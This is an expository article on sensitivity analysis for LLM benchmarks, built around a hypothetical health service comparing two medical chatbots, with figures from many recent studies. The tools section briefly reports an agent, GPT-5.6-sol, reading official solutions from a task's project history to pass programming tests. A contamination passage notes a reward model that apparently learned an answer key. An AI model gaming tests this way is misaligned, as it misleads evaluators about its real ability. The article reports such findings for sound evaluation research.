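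That range is less damaging than it sounds because it compares the best and worst of thousands of prompts, each scored on only 100 questions. One of the orderings also puts the correct answer first every time, which would give a nearly perfect score to a model that always picked the first option. The averages are more informative. When Habba and colleagues averaged over the other four features, phrasing alone changed the accuracy of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model by 8 points. In 35 of 57 subjects, this model's score with the original prompt, the one usually reported, was more than one standard deviation above its average over all prompts.

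Nalbandyan and colleagues tested larger models, with up to 405 billion parameters, and graded their written answers. Without the single-letter prompt, accuracy varied by 1.3 to 15.2 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, depending on the model. On a mathematics test it varied by 2 to 7.9 points, and no model had a consistency rate above 70%. But when they kept the prompt fixed and changed only the random seed, at a temperature of 0.7, no model's consistency rate on that test exceeded 75%. Some of the apparent sensitivity to prompts may therefore be ordinary disagreement between reruns.

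Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, study what they call prompt multiplicity, where prompts with similar overall accuracy produce different answers to individual questions. They tested 16 models on eight benchmarks of factual errors and measured ambiguity, the share of questions on which at least two prompts lead to different answers. On Med-HALT, a medical test, the older model GPT-NeoX-20B scored 29%, give or take 0.4 points, but its answers to 52% of the questions depended on the prompt. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, it scored 20% and its ambiguity was 23%.

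If a model's answer changes with the prompt, asking again may expose its uncertainty, but this won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. On one Med-HALT question, Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline for a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease no matter how Ganesh and colleagues ordered the options, even though the drug has known risks in pregnancy. The ambiguity percentages need careful interpretation, because adding prompts can raise them but not lower them. They are also based on the probabilities that the models assigned to the options, and the models' written answers might have been different.

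In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) reworded the answer options instead of the instruction. When evaluators score a model by the probability of each option's exact words, the model can lose marks because the correct answer contains an unfamiliar phrase. To measure this effect, they trained English and Spanish models on original and translated versions of the same documents, so that both should know the same facts. On a school science test, the smallest English model scored 71.6% and the smallest Spanish model 66.3%. When the two models wrote out their answers, the English model scored 33.1% and the Spanish model 33.2%.

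Their method, ParaEval, creates five paraphrases of every option and scores the option by its most probable version. It reduced false gaps of more than 2 points to less than 1. The wrong options need paraphrases too, because rewording only the correct answers raised the small models' accuracy by about 8 points, and rewording only the wrong ones lowered it by about 12. Janeiro and colleagues use the most probable version because they want to know whether a model knows a fact in any form. An average would instead measure whether it recognises the fact in every form.

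### A flaw in the models or in the marking?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They first scored the models with standard automatic methods, comparing the probabilities of the options on multiple-choice tests and extracting answers by fixed rules on two of the other benchmarks. They then had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compare each written reply with the correct answer.

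On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with the first method and 0.5 points with the second. Rankings were also more stable with the second method. For the four open models, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On a mathematics test, where the fixed rules already recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with both methods.

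On the multiple-choice tests, this comparison changed both what the evaluator took from the model (probabilities or written text) and how the marking worked, so it can't show which change mattered more. The mathematics result suggests that careful rules can be as stable as an LLM judge when both mark the written answer. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge may also be sensitive to its own prompt.

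A model's average score can stay steady across templates even when its grades on individual questions change. People graded one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Overall, 73% of the questions got the same grade all 12 times, compared with only 52% on GPQA and 88% on the most stable benchmark. Hua and colleagues take this as further evidence that templates matter little. That is fair for a benchmark average, but less reassuring for a patient who asks a question once, because the template can change how good that one answer is.

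The study is also limited in scope. Its newest model dates from April 2025, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and every question had a known answer. Prompts may matter more in open-ended work. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in originality and repeated sampling for 11%. But for fluency, which in creativity research usually means the number of ideas, prompts accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%.

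Studies of newer models mostly support Hua and colleagues' findings on paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on six multiple-choice tests. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the worst change of each kind.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Six open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0 to 1.2 |
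| Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.1 to 9.4 |
| Stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 to 21.6 |

Paraphrasing had little effect on the accuracy of any model except GPT-5, but errors in the text lowered the accuracy of all of them. The figures are probably somewhat too high, because each is the worst result in its group and comes from single runs. Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change reordered the six open models in 63% of cases. That percentage counts even small differences in order, and the rankings before and after a change still had average correlations of 0.63 to 0.96.

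Reasoning seems to make the wording of an instruction less important. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice tests. Prompts such as "think step by step" raised accuracy by about 4 to 5 points in eight models without built-in reasoning. In four models with it, none of these prompts changed the average by more than about half a point. Reasoning helps less with garbled text. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, errors in the prompt still lowered its score by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without reasoning.

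Results for one group of models may not carry over to another. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), sending the prompt twice improved results for 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and worsened none. Preet and colleagues tried the same method on different models and found no improvement.

### Using a few prompts to represent many

If the estimand covers any ordinary wording, the wordings tested are a sample, just as the questions are. In the example, A's score has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points across wordings, after subtracting run-to-run variation. The standard error of 2.6 points for A's general accuracy did not include this variation. Including it raises the standard error to about 3.5 points, and averaging over ten wordings lowers it to 2.7. This calculation treats the ten as a random sample of ordinary wordings, which is optimistic if one person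 wrote them all in one sitting.

An evaluation can use ten wordings without running every question ten times. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues, 2025) spreads ten prompts evenly over the questions of each task, so each question runs only once and the score is still an average over prompts. If the health service did this, it should give both chatbots the same wording of each question, to keep the comparison paired.

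This gives an average but says little about the best or worst prompts. For those, Maia Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval. Suppose that the health service has 100 wordings and 200 questions, which makes 20,000 combinations. PromptEval runs only a few of them, say 400, chosen so that each wording gets about four questions and each question about two wordings. Four questions are far too few to judge a wording by its raw score, since they might all be easy. The method therefore estimates a number *θ* for how helpful each wording is and a number *β* for how hard each question is, using

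probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *β*))

It uses this formula to estimate the results of the combinations it didn't run, then calculates a score for each wording and the median and percentiles of those scores. It can also use features of the wordings, such as their punctuation or meaning, so that the results for one wording affect the estimates for similar wordings.

In tests on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 57 subjects, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates with about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations. The median was easy to estimate, but the extreme percentiles needed more data. The full results also gave less cause for concern than early findings had, because Llama 3 70B Instruct ranked first across all subjects combined with every template. Within single subjects, however, a typical model's best and worst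 templates were about 10 points apart.

PromptEval's results apply only to the pool of prompts it starts with, and Maia Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose that pool. The formula also assumes that a helpful wording helps on every question. A wording that caused problems only on questions about children's doses would break this assumption, and the health service might never notice.

### Changing the model settings

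An evaluator can average results over prompt wordings, but an average over model settings is rarely meaningful, because a chatbot generates each response at a single temperature. *Hidden Measurement Error* therefore recommends reporting how the result changes with a setting such as temperature.

**Temperature.** *Clash of Languages* (2026) examines how the political neutrality of models' writing changes with the prompt's language. The main study used a temperature of 0.7, as deployed products do. As a check, the researchers regenerated the passages from five of the eleven models at temperature zero and changed nothing else. Language accounted for 70.4% of the systematic variation, compared with 70.9% for the same five models at 0.7.

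**Token limit.** Evaluators usually cap the length of a reply, and a model that hits the cap may be cut off before it answers. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four models with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B beat GPT-OSS 20B by 62% to 49% at 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS led from 512 tokens upwards and reached 95% at 4,096. On harder mathematics, GPT-OSS came first at 4,096 tokens if cut-off replies counted as wrong, while Qwen 3 32B came first on the problems that all four models finished. The first of these two rankings measures accuracy within the limit, and the second measures accuracy when models have enough room to finish. The second also over-represents easier problems, because models finish those more often.

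Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report that models sometimes lost a correct answer when the token limit rose, even when both replies were complete, and they attribute this to overthinking. Variation between runs is a more likely explanation. A token limit normally just cuts a reply off, so at temperature zero a reply that finished within 1,024 tokens should be the same with a limit of 2,048, unless the system varies between runs. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by generating each reply once, with a very high limit, and then applying shorter limits to the saved text. Accuracy still fell at lower limits, by very different amounts for different models.

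**Reasoning effort.** Many models now let the user choose how much they reason. Preet and colleagues found that switching reasoning on raised accuracy by 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Multiplying the reasoning budget by eight then added at most 2.1 points. They also checked the logs to see whether the setting had worked. GPT-5 still reasoned on 18% of questions when they requested no reasoning, so they excluded that model from the on-off comparison.

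Raising a model's effort setting can appear to make its performance worse. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6-sol as an agent, a system that takes many steps and uses tools, on 89 computing tasks. At the highest effort level, it solved five tasks that it had failed at the second-highest level, but failed eight that it had solved. These were single runs, and when Sun and colleagues repeated another test four times, such losses were about as common as expected by chance. The results therefore don't show that the extra effort made the model worse.

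Effort and token limit also interact. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort used up its 64,000-token output limit before finishing its answer, so the researchers ran it at medium. An evaluator who changed only the effort setting could easily mistake cut-off replies for poor reasoning. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) treats each reasoning setting of a model as a separate system, which makes sense when users choose the setting.

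**System prompt.** This is the text that a developer places before the conversation. Ku compared having no system prompt with having one that described the model as an expert tutor and prescribed a method, and with the single-letter instruction. A model passed a comparison only if an equivalence test ruled out a difference of 2 points or more. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed every comparison. Two small models passed none, even though their overall scores differed by at most 1.5 points between prompts, because 1,037 questions are too few to rule out a 2-point difference at an accuracy of around 60%. The test was easier for the larger models, which got at least 97% right and had few borderline answers that could change. Evaluators of hosted chatbots may not control the whole prompt. Habba and colleagues avoided such chatbots partly because providers alter prompts in ways they don't disclose.

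**Tools and software.** An agent's score also depends on the software that runs it and the files and websites it can reach. *Safety Under Scaffolding* varies this software in safety tests. Sun and colleagues found that one set of programming tasks came with the project's full history, which could contain the official solution. GPT-5.6-sol looked at that solution in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate at the highest effort fell from 77% to 59%, and the other seven models also did worse. As a measure of how well an agent solves programming problems, the second result corrects the first, so it would be a mistake to average the two or report them as a range.

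## Changing the test questions

The health service also chose its 200 questions and their reference answers. It can test the effect of that choice by removing questions, rewriting them or writing new ones. Removing questions usually leaves the estimand unchanged, but a rewritten question may test a different ability, so a lower score does not necessarily count against the original finding.

### Leaving out one topic at a time

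If the 200 questions cover five topics, the health service can recalculate A's lead five times, leaving out a different topic each time.

| Topic left out | Questions | Only A right | Only B right | A's lead on the rest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 50 | 11 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Children's illnesses | 40 | 4 | 3 | 6.9 |
| Heart disease | 40 | 3 | 2 | 6.9 |
| Skin problems | 35 | 2 | 2 | 7.3 |
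| Mental health | 35 | 2 | 2 | 7.3 |

Most of A's lead comes from the 50 questions about medicines. Leaving them out reduces the lead by 4.7 points. Leaving out 50 questions at random would typically move it by about 1.6 points, so a fall this large is unlikely to be chance, even with five topics to pick from. The interval for A's lead on the other 150 questions runs from −4.5 to 7.2 points, so it is unclear whether A is better on those topics.

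How much this matters depends on the estimand. If a quarter of real patients' questions are about medicines, the 6-point lead correctly answers the health service's question, and the breakdown is a secondary analysis that shows where the lead comes from. If the collection contains many such questions only by chance, the lead is fragile, because an equally defensible mix could change it.

Studies that pool several benchmarks can check their results by leaving out one benchmark at a time. *Safety-Flag* (2026) does this with seven benchmarks and five models that flag harmful content. It also ranks the models by their main accuracy score on random samples of 50 or 100 items from each benchmark, instead of 200. The ranking stayed the same in 92% of 200 draws with 50 items per benchmark, and in every draw with 100. The sampling results are good evidence that the benchmarks are large enough, but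 they can't show whether the ranking depends on any one benchmark, because every draw includes all seven.

### Wrong reference answers

Dropping questions with wrong reference answers does not change the estimand, because the health service wants to know how often the chatbots are right, not how often they match a faulty answer key. Such questions are common in medical tests. For *Medmarks* (2026), a physician reviewed samples from four of these tests and found, for example, a question that asked for the correct blade angle for a dental procedure but offered only the letters A, B, C and D as options.

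Label errors matter most when scores are close to 100%. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 172 questions from Spanish medical exams, and GPT-6 Sol got 171 right. The one answer marked wrong was about preventing hip fractures. Four other models also disagreed with the official answer, which is more than a decade old and may no longer reflect current practice.

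An evaluator can't ask a doctor to recheck every question in a large benchmark, but the tested models' results can show which ones to check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) uses statistical models that jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. A question stands out in these models if strong test-takers fail it more often than weak ones. Of the questions the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Land also found that later benchmarks copy errors from earlier ones, so agreement between two benchmarks may be weaker evidence than it seems.

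Correcting a test's labels can change scores a lot. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined 598 images from a difficult image-recognition test. When the researchers also accepted the class that two judges proposed for each mislabelled image, the best model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 53.0%. Accepting extra answers can never lower a score, so some rise was almost inevitable and only its size is informative. On another image test, the same procedure moved the best score by just 0.4 points. The judges had missed almost all the errors that the study's annotator found in that test, so the small change doesn't show that its labels were better.

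Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used AI models from three companies to check a test set of paired replies, where people had marked the better reply in each pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors, but at least two of the three models agreed on only 118, and all three on only 38. The researchers scored the test both with the 191 pairs removed and with their labels repaired.

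Removing questions with wrong reference answers can lead to a different conclusion from correcting those answers. Suppose a doctor finds six wrong reference answers, five among the 22 questions marked correct only for A and one among the 10 marked correct only for B. Removing all six questions leaves A ahead by 17 to 9, a lead of 4.1 points on 194 questions. If the doctor instead corrects the reference answers, and B turns out to have given four of the first five and A the sixth, A leads by only 18 to 13, or 2.5 points on all 200 questions. A's lead therefore exceeds the health service's 3-point margin after removal but not after correction. Correction is better when the new answers are trustworthy, because it keeps every question and so doesn't make the test easier by discarding difficult ones.

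The doctor should review the 54 of the 200 questions on which at least one chatbot was marked wrong, without knowing which one. Where both were marked right, correcting a wrong reference answer would normally lower each score by one point and leave the lead unchanged. Reviewing only A's 32 failures would be unfair, because corrections there could raise A's score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit with this limitation. Three experts had already reviewed each problem in that programming benchmark, but flaws remained, and OpenAI looked for them in 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve. This is an efficient way to find tests that reject correct solutions, but it will tend to miss tests that accept wrong ones.

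*BenchMarker* (2026) ranked ten models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, then removed badly written questions and ranked the models again. Models moved by up to two places, more than when it removed the same number of questions at random. The random comparison is worth copying because removing any questions will disturb a close ranking.

### Questions the model has already seen

A chatbot may answer a test question correctly because the question was in its training data, and such an answer is weak evidence of how it will handle a patient's new question. Removing these questions therefore leaves the estimand unchanged, but finding them is difficult. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a large collection of web text used for training and found 27.7% of the questions in the general-knowledge test MMLU and 16.2% of those in MMLU-Pro.

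Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders need indirect tests, such as hiding one answer option and seeing whether the model reproduces it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compared methods on 513 MMLU questions. Text matching flagged 13.8% of them, while hiding words or options produced signs of memorisation on 72.5%. A check that removes suspect questions would therefore look very different depending on the method. Agreement with wrong labels can also suggest memorisation. Land found that one reward model (a model that scores replies, often for use in training) agreed with 78% of the mislabelled answers, while similar models agreed with 38%, so the first model may have learned the answer key.

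Removing contaminated questions often has only a modest effect on scores. *IronLLM* (2026) removed overlapping questions from its benchmarks, and most of its model's scores moved by no more than 2.5 points. In *BenchMarker*, removing contaminated questions left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. These results cover only the contamination that the researchers could detect, and newer models may have more of it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that contamination worsened sharply within a month and has spread from the later stages of training to base models, which have had only the first stage. Evaluators can get a range of scores by scoring a model twice, once with leaked questions removed and once with no credit given for them. Removal assumes that the model would have done as well on the leaked questions as on the others. Giving no credit is harsher, because the model could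 have answered some of them correctly without the leak.

Using new questions avoids the problem of detecting contamination. For *CoEval* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a small model, with half a billion parameters, on 200 public science questions until it had memorised them. It then outranked the much stronger gpt-4o-mini on those questions, but not on 100 new ones. The researchers also compared 400 generated questions with 491 items from five public benchmarks and found no shared run of 13 words. This rules out copying from those items, but not paraphrasing them. For *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), researchers hid parts of newly generated problems and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill them in. All three succeeded much less often than on existing benchmarks. The researchers suspect that patterns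 in the answer options explain some of the remaining correct guesses.

New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones. If A's score falls by 10 points on the new questions and B's by 9, the new set is probably harder. If only A's falls, memorisation becomes a more likely explanation. The health service must also allow for chance. With two independent sets of 200 questions, the difference between A's two leads has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a sound result would fail the 3-point margin nearly half the time.

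Whether a question is new to a model also depends on when the model was trained. Madrid-García and colleagues compared models' scores on older exam questions with their scores on 30 questions from the three most recent exams. For three of the specialised models, the two scores differed by no more than 4 points. But 30 questions give only a rough estimate, and models tested in October 2026 could have been trained on many of the newer questions too.

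### Shuffled options and translated questions

The order of options in a multiple-choice test is usually arbitrary, so shuffling them doesn't change the estimand. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) cites a finding that reordering MMLU's options moved models by up to eight places in a ranking. A fair shuffle puts the correct answer in each position equally often. Options such as "both A and B" need to be rewritten or left in place. The health service can skip this check because its patients ask open questions, and adding options would change the task. When *Green Shielding* (2026) instead hid the options, accuracy fell by 22.2% on one medical test and 3.9% on another.

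Translating the test questions keeps the estimand the same only if the chatbot will serve speakers of both languages. GPT-6 Sol got the same 171 of 172 rheumatology questions right in Spanish and English, but with so few errors, a difference between the languages would be hard to detect. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing a reply, chose different options in the two languages on 10 of the 172 questions. Across three identical runs in each language, its answer varied for only 5 of the 344 combinations of question and language, so the language probably affected some of its answers. Its accuracy differed by −1.2 percentage points (English minus Spanish), with an interval from −5.2 to 2.3, which is too wide to establish that its accuracy is equivalent in the two languages.

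Poorly translated questions can make a model look worse than it is. Madrid-García and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review machine translations against the Spanish. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) examined flaws in Icelandic tests, including machine-translated ones, but did not measure how they affected rankings. A bilingual doctor could review a sample of the health service's questions before the chatbots answer them.

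### Altered questions

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), an early and influential test of this kind, created new versions of school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. The method of solution stayed the same, although a new number can make the arithmetic harder.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on American medical licensing exams, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions, reasoning step by step. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. The other three models each gave between 18 and 25 fewer correct answers. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that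 truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same, and that the drops suggest pattern matching.

Later studies found the same weakness in newer models. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) gave models seven versions of each medical question. Three large models scored 81% to 91% on six of the versions, but 55% to 64% when "None of the provided options" replaced the correct answer. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models. On difficult published cases where "None of the Above" was correct, GPT-5.2 chose it only about half the time. Madrid-García and colleagues added "None of the above" to the options for 18 cases in which none of the listed diagnoses was right, and GPT-6 Sol never chose it.

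These failures may not show a lack of reasoning, because people also find such questions harder. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418. To choose "none", a test-taker must be confident that every listed option is wrong, whereas the original question only requires recognising the best one. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, a guide for exam writers, warns that the change may turn an item into a true-or-false question. Instructions can also add to the confusion, as when GPT-6 Sol had to say "which option is the most likely diagnosis". A reader could reasonably take that as a request for the best diagnosis on the list.

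Tam and colleagues replaced the right option with "None of the above" and, as a control, did the same with a wrong option. Across 28 models, replacing a wrong option did little harm, but replacing the right one lowered accuracy by 30% to 50%. The fall was much smaller in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer first and then see that it is missing. This suggests that the difficulty lies in rejecting plausible options, not in the unfamiliar phrase. The phrase still matters, because GPT-5.2's rate of about 50% halved when Guo and colleagues replaced "None of the Above" with "I don't know". They treat the two phrases as equivalent ways of declining to answer, but a model that has ruled out every option has no reason to choose "I don't know".

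Cocchieri and colleagues offer stronger evidence for pattern matching. When they hid the questions and showed three models only the options, accuracy was still typically 40% to 50%, compared with 25% for guessing. The models therefore probably got some of their marks on the original tests from clues in the options. The overall reliability score needs more caution. GPT-5-mini averaged 84.4% across the seven versions but got only 58.0% of questions right in all seven. That share could not exceed its 64.1% score on the "none" version, so a score that excludes this version would be useful to anyone who thinks it tests a different skill.

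The altered questions are best treated as a secondary analysis. DeepSeek-R1's original score of 63 out of 68 is still a fair measure of its performance on those exam questions. Its lower score on the altered questions counts against the broader claim that the model would detect when every suggested diagnosis is wrong, which is a valuable skill in a clinic.

### The smallest set that reverses a result

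An evaluator can also search for the questions whose removal would most reduce A's lead, even if there is no other reason to remove them. Removing 12 of the 22 questions that only A got right would erase the lead, as would changing 12 grades. Those 12 questions are 6% of the test, and removing a thirteenth would put B ahead.

The search is easy here because each question's contribution is obvious. In more complicated analyses, one item can affect every estimate, and trying all the combinations takes too long. Removing every possible set of four items from 400 would mean more than a billion analyses, or 33 years at one per second. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a shortcut for economics. They give each item *n* a weight *w*, which is 1 if it stays and 0 if it goes, and calculate its influence *ψ*, the rate at which the result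 changes with that weight. Then

new result ≈ original result + the sum of (*wₙ* − 1) × *ψₙ* over all items

The most damaging set contains the items with the largest influence in the relevant direction. For A's lead, each question that only A got right has an influence of 0.47 points, so the formula predicts a lead of 6 − 12 × 0.47 = 0.36 points after 12 removals, while the true lead is 0. Because the formula is approximate, the last step is to remove the chosen items and repeat the full analysis. If the result reverses, it is certainly fragile, but if it doesn't, the approximation may have missed another set that would have reversed it.

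Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, applied the method to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate the models with a formula in which the chance that one model beats another depends on the difference between their ratings. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. In both, one of the two leading models had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert votes, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%.

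Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench may be more robust because it uses expert voters and better questions. It may also help that MT-bench compares only six models. The top two models on Chatbot Arena were versions of GPT-4 with almost equal ratings, and Huang and colleagues found that rankings were more fragile when ratings were close. The two votes show that first place was nearly a tie, which is a much narrower problem than the whole ranking being unreliable.

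**Hand-picked and random removals.** If the health service removed 12 questions at random, A's lead would usually stay between about 4.6 and 7.4 points. The chance of randomly picking 12 that only A got right is roughly one in nine trillion. Even removing half the test at random would erase the lead only about one time in 40. Random removal shows how much the result depends on which questions happened to be in the sample, which the standard error already measures. Removing the hand-picked set shows how few questions would have to be wrong, missing or unrepresentative, all in A's favour, to produce the lead.

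Adding more questions reduces the standard error but doesn't make the result less sensitive to removing a small share of them. With 20,000 questions and the same proportions, the standard error of A's lead would fall from 2.8 points to 0.28, but removing 6% of the questions would still erase the lead. Broderick and colleagues found that in a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one of 16,500 observations changed the sign of the estimated effect on profits. They advise researchers to keep fragile results but be more cautious about applying them to somewhat different populations.

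This check measures how fragile A's lead is. It doesn't provide an alternative estimate of the lead, because dropping 12 questions just because A got them right would be indefensible. In practice, the check is useful for showing which questions to inspect. Of the 22 questions that only A got right, 11 are about medicines. If all 11 came from a website that A's developer had used for training, removing them would be reasonable, and A's lead would shrink to one question.

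## Changing the metric or the grader

The health service's scores of 84% and 78% depend on someone having marked every reply right or wrong. A reply to a patient is usually a paragraph or more, so the evaluator needs a way to turn it into a number. Suppose a patient asks how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take in a day. With exact matching, a program searches the reply for "4 grams". This costs little and gives the same result every time, but it marks a reply that says "eight 500 mg tablets" as wrong. A doctor could instead rate the reply from 1 to 7, or follow a rubric, a written list of what a good reply must contain. An LLM judge can do either job for less money, and it can also pick the better of two chatbots' replies.

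A sensitivity analysis can change the metric (the rule that turns marks into a score), the cut-off for a pass, the rating scale, the grader's instructions or the grader. The evaluator can regrade the chatbots' saved replies instead of collecting new ones.

### Partial credit and cut-offs

Suppose the rubric lists four facts for each of ten questions. A includes all four facts in six replies and one fact in each of the other four. B includes all four facts in four replies and three facts in each of the other six.

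| Scoring rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A reply needs all four facts | 60% | 40% |
| Each fact earns a quarter of a mark | 70% | 85% |
| A reply needs at least three facts | 60% | 100% |

A is ahead only if a reply must contain all four facts to count as correct. The estimand should determine which rule to use. If one of the four facts is that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, a reply that omits it could lead to an overdose, so the health service has good reason to require all four. The partial-credit score is then a secondary analysis. If the health service wrote only that it would measure "accuracy", both rules are defensible and it can't yet name a winner.

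Some official exams use a rule between these extremes. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) applies the marking scheme of Vietnam's 2025 school-leaving exams, where each further correct part of a question earns more than the one before. Errors therefore lower the score more when they are spread over many questions than when they are concentrated in a few. Qwen3.5-27B placed thirteen percentiles lower on the history exam under this scheme than under simple accuracy.

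Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models suddenly gain some abilities as they grow. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing metrics could create such jumps. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. The chance of an exact match is *p*⁵, so when *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. But when *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy with two continuous measures, performance still jumped at a certain point in training. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), however, describes a reanalysis of thousands of models that found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported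 jumps but not all.

A metric check is most informative when the new metric doesn't share the old one's weaknesses. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) tested how varied models' replies are by having 23 models answer 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, 50 times each. The researchers measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. Two replies from the same model had an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.66 for replies from two different people. An embedding model might place texts in some languages close together whatever their content, so the researchers tried two others. Because all three could still share a flaw, they also counted the four-character sequences that two replies had in common, which requires no embedding model. The models' replies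 were more alike than people's in all 13 languages under every measure. The size of the gap was less robust. Basque always had the smallest gap, but the character count ranked the other twelve languages very differently from the embedding models.

When a metric counts the outputs that reach a cut-off, the simplest check is to compare the models again without it. With a cut-off of 80, a model whose translations typically score 79 can look far worse than one whose translations score 81. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports the share of translations that score at least 80, then compares the models on their average scores and on a single overall rating from the judge. The rankings were stable. The weights in a combined score need a similar check. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), the researchers set the weights by judgement,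 so they recalculated the ranking under other rules. The same four models stayed at the top and the same two at the bottom, and the researchers limit their claims to those groupings.

### Rewording one judge's instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the judge model fixed and varied only its prompt. The study used HarmBench, a safety test with 400 requests for harmful content, which scores a model by the share of requests it answers harmfully. Zhang collected one reply to each request from each of six models and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them all with 12 prompts. Half of the prompts told the judge to assess each claim separately, and the other half asked for one overall verdict. Within each half, some prompts also gave the judge the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings, and all 12 prompts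 defined harm in the same way.

DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate varied by 24.2 points, from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording a prompt within one of the four combinations moved DeepSeek's rate by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points across all 12 prompts. Zhang didn't rerun any prompt unchanged, but run-to-run variation could easily explain GPT-4.1's range and is very unlikely to explain DeepSeek's, since even a rerun that changed 10% of the verdicts at random would typically move the rate by less than 2 points.

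The third wording gave DeepSeek its highest rate in all four combinations. Zhang points out that this wording calls the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", which might make it stricter. But the third wording also gave the highest rates when the prompt assigned no role, so the role can't be the full explanation.

Much of the variation came from the 100 requests about copyright, where the harmful-response rate moved by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. The average rate for the six models varied by about 12 points, and copyright could account for about 10 of them. The shared definition of harm depends on whether a reply gives "specific, actionable information", which is hard to apply to a paraphrase of a copyrighted text. Reporting copyright separately would make the score for the other categories much steadier.

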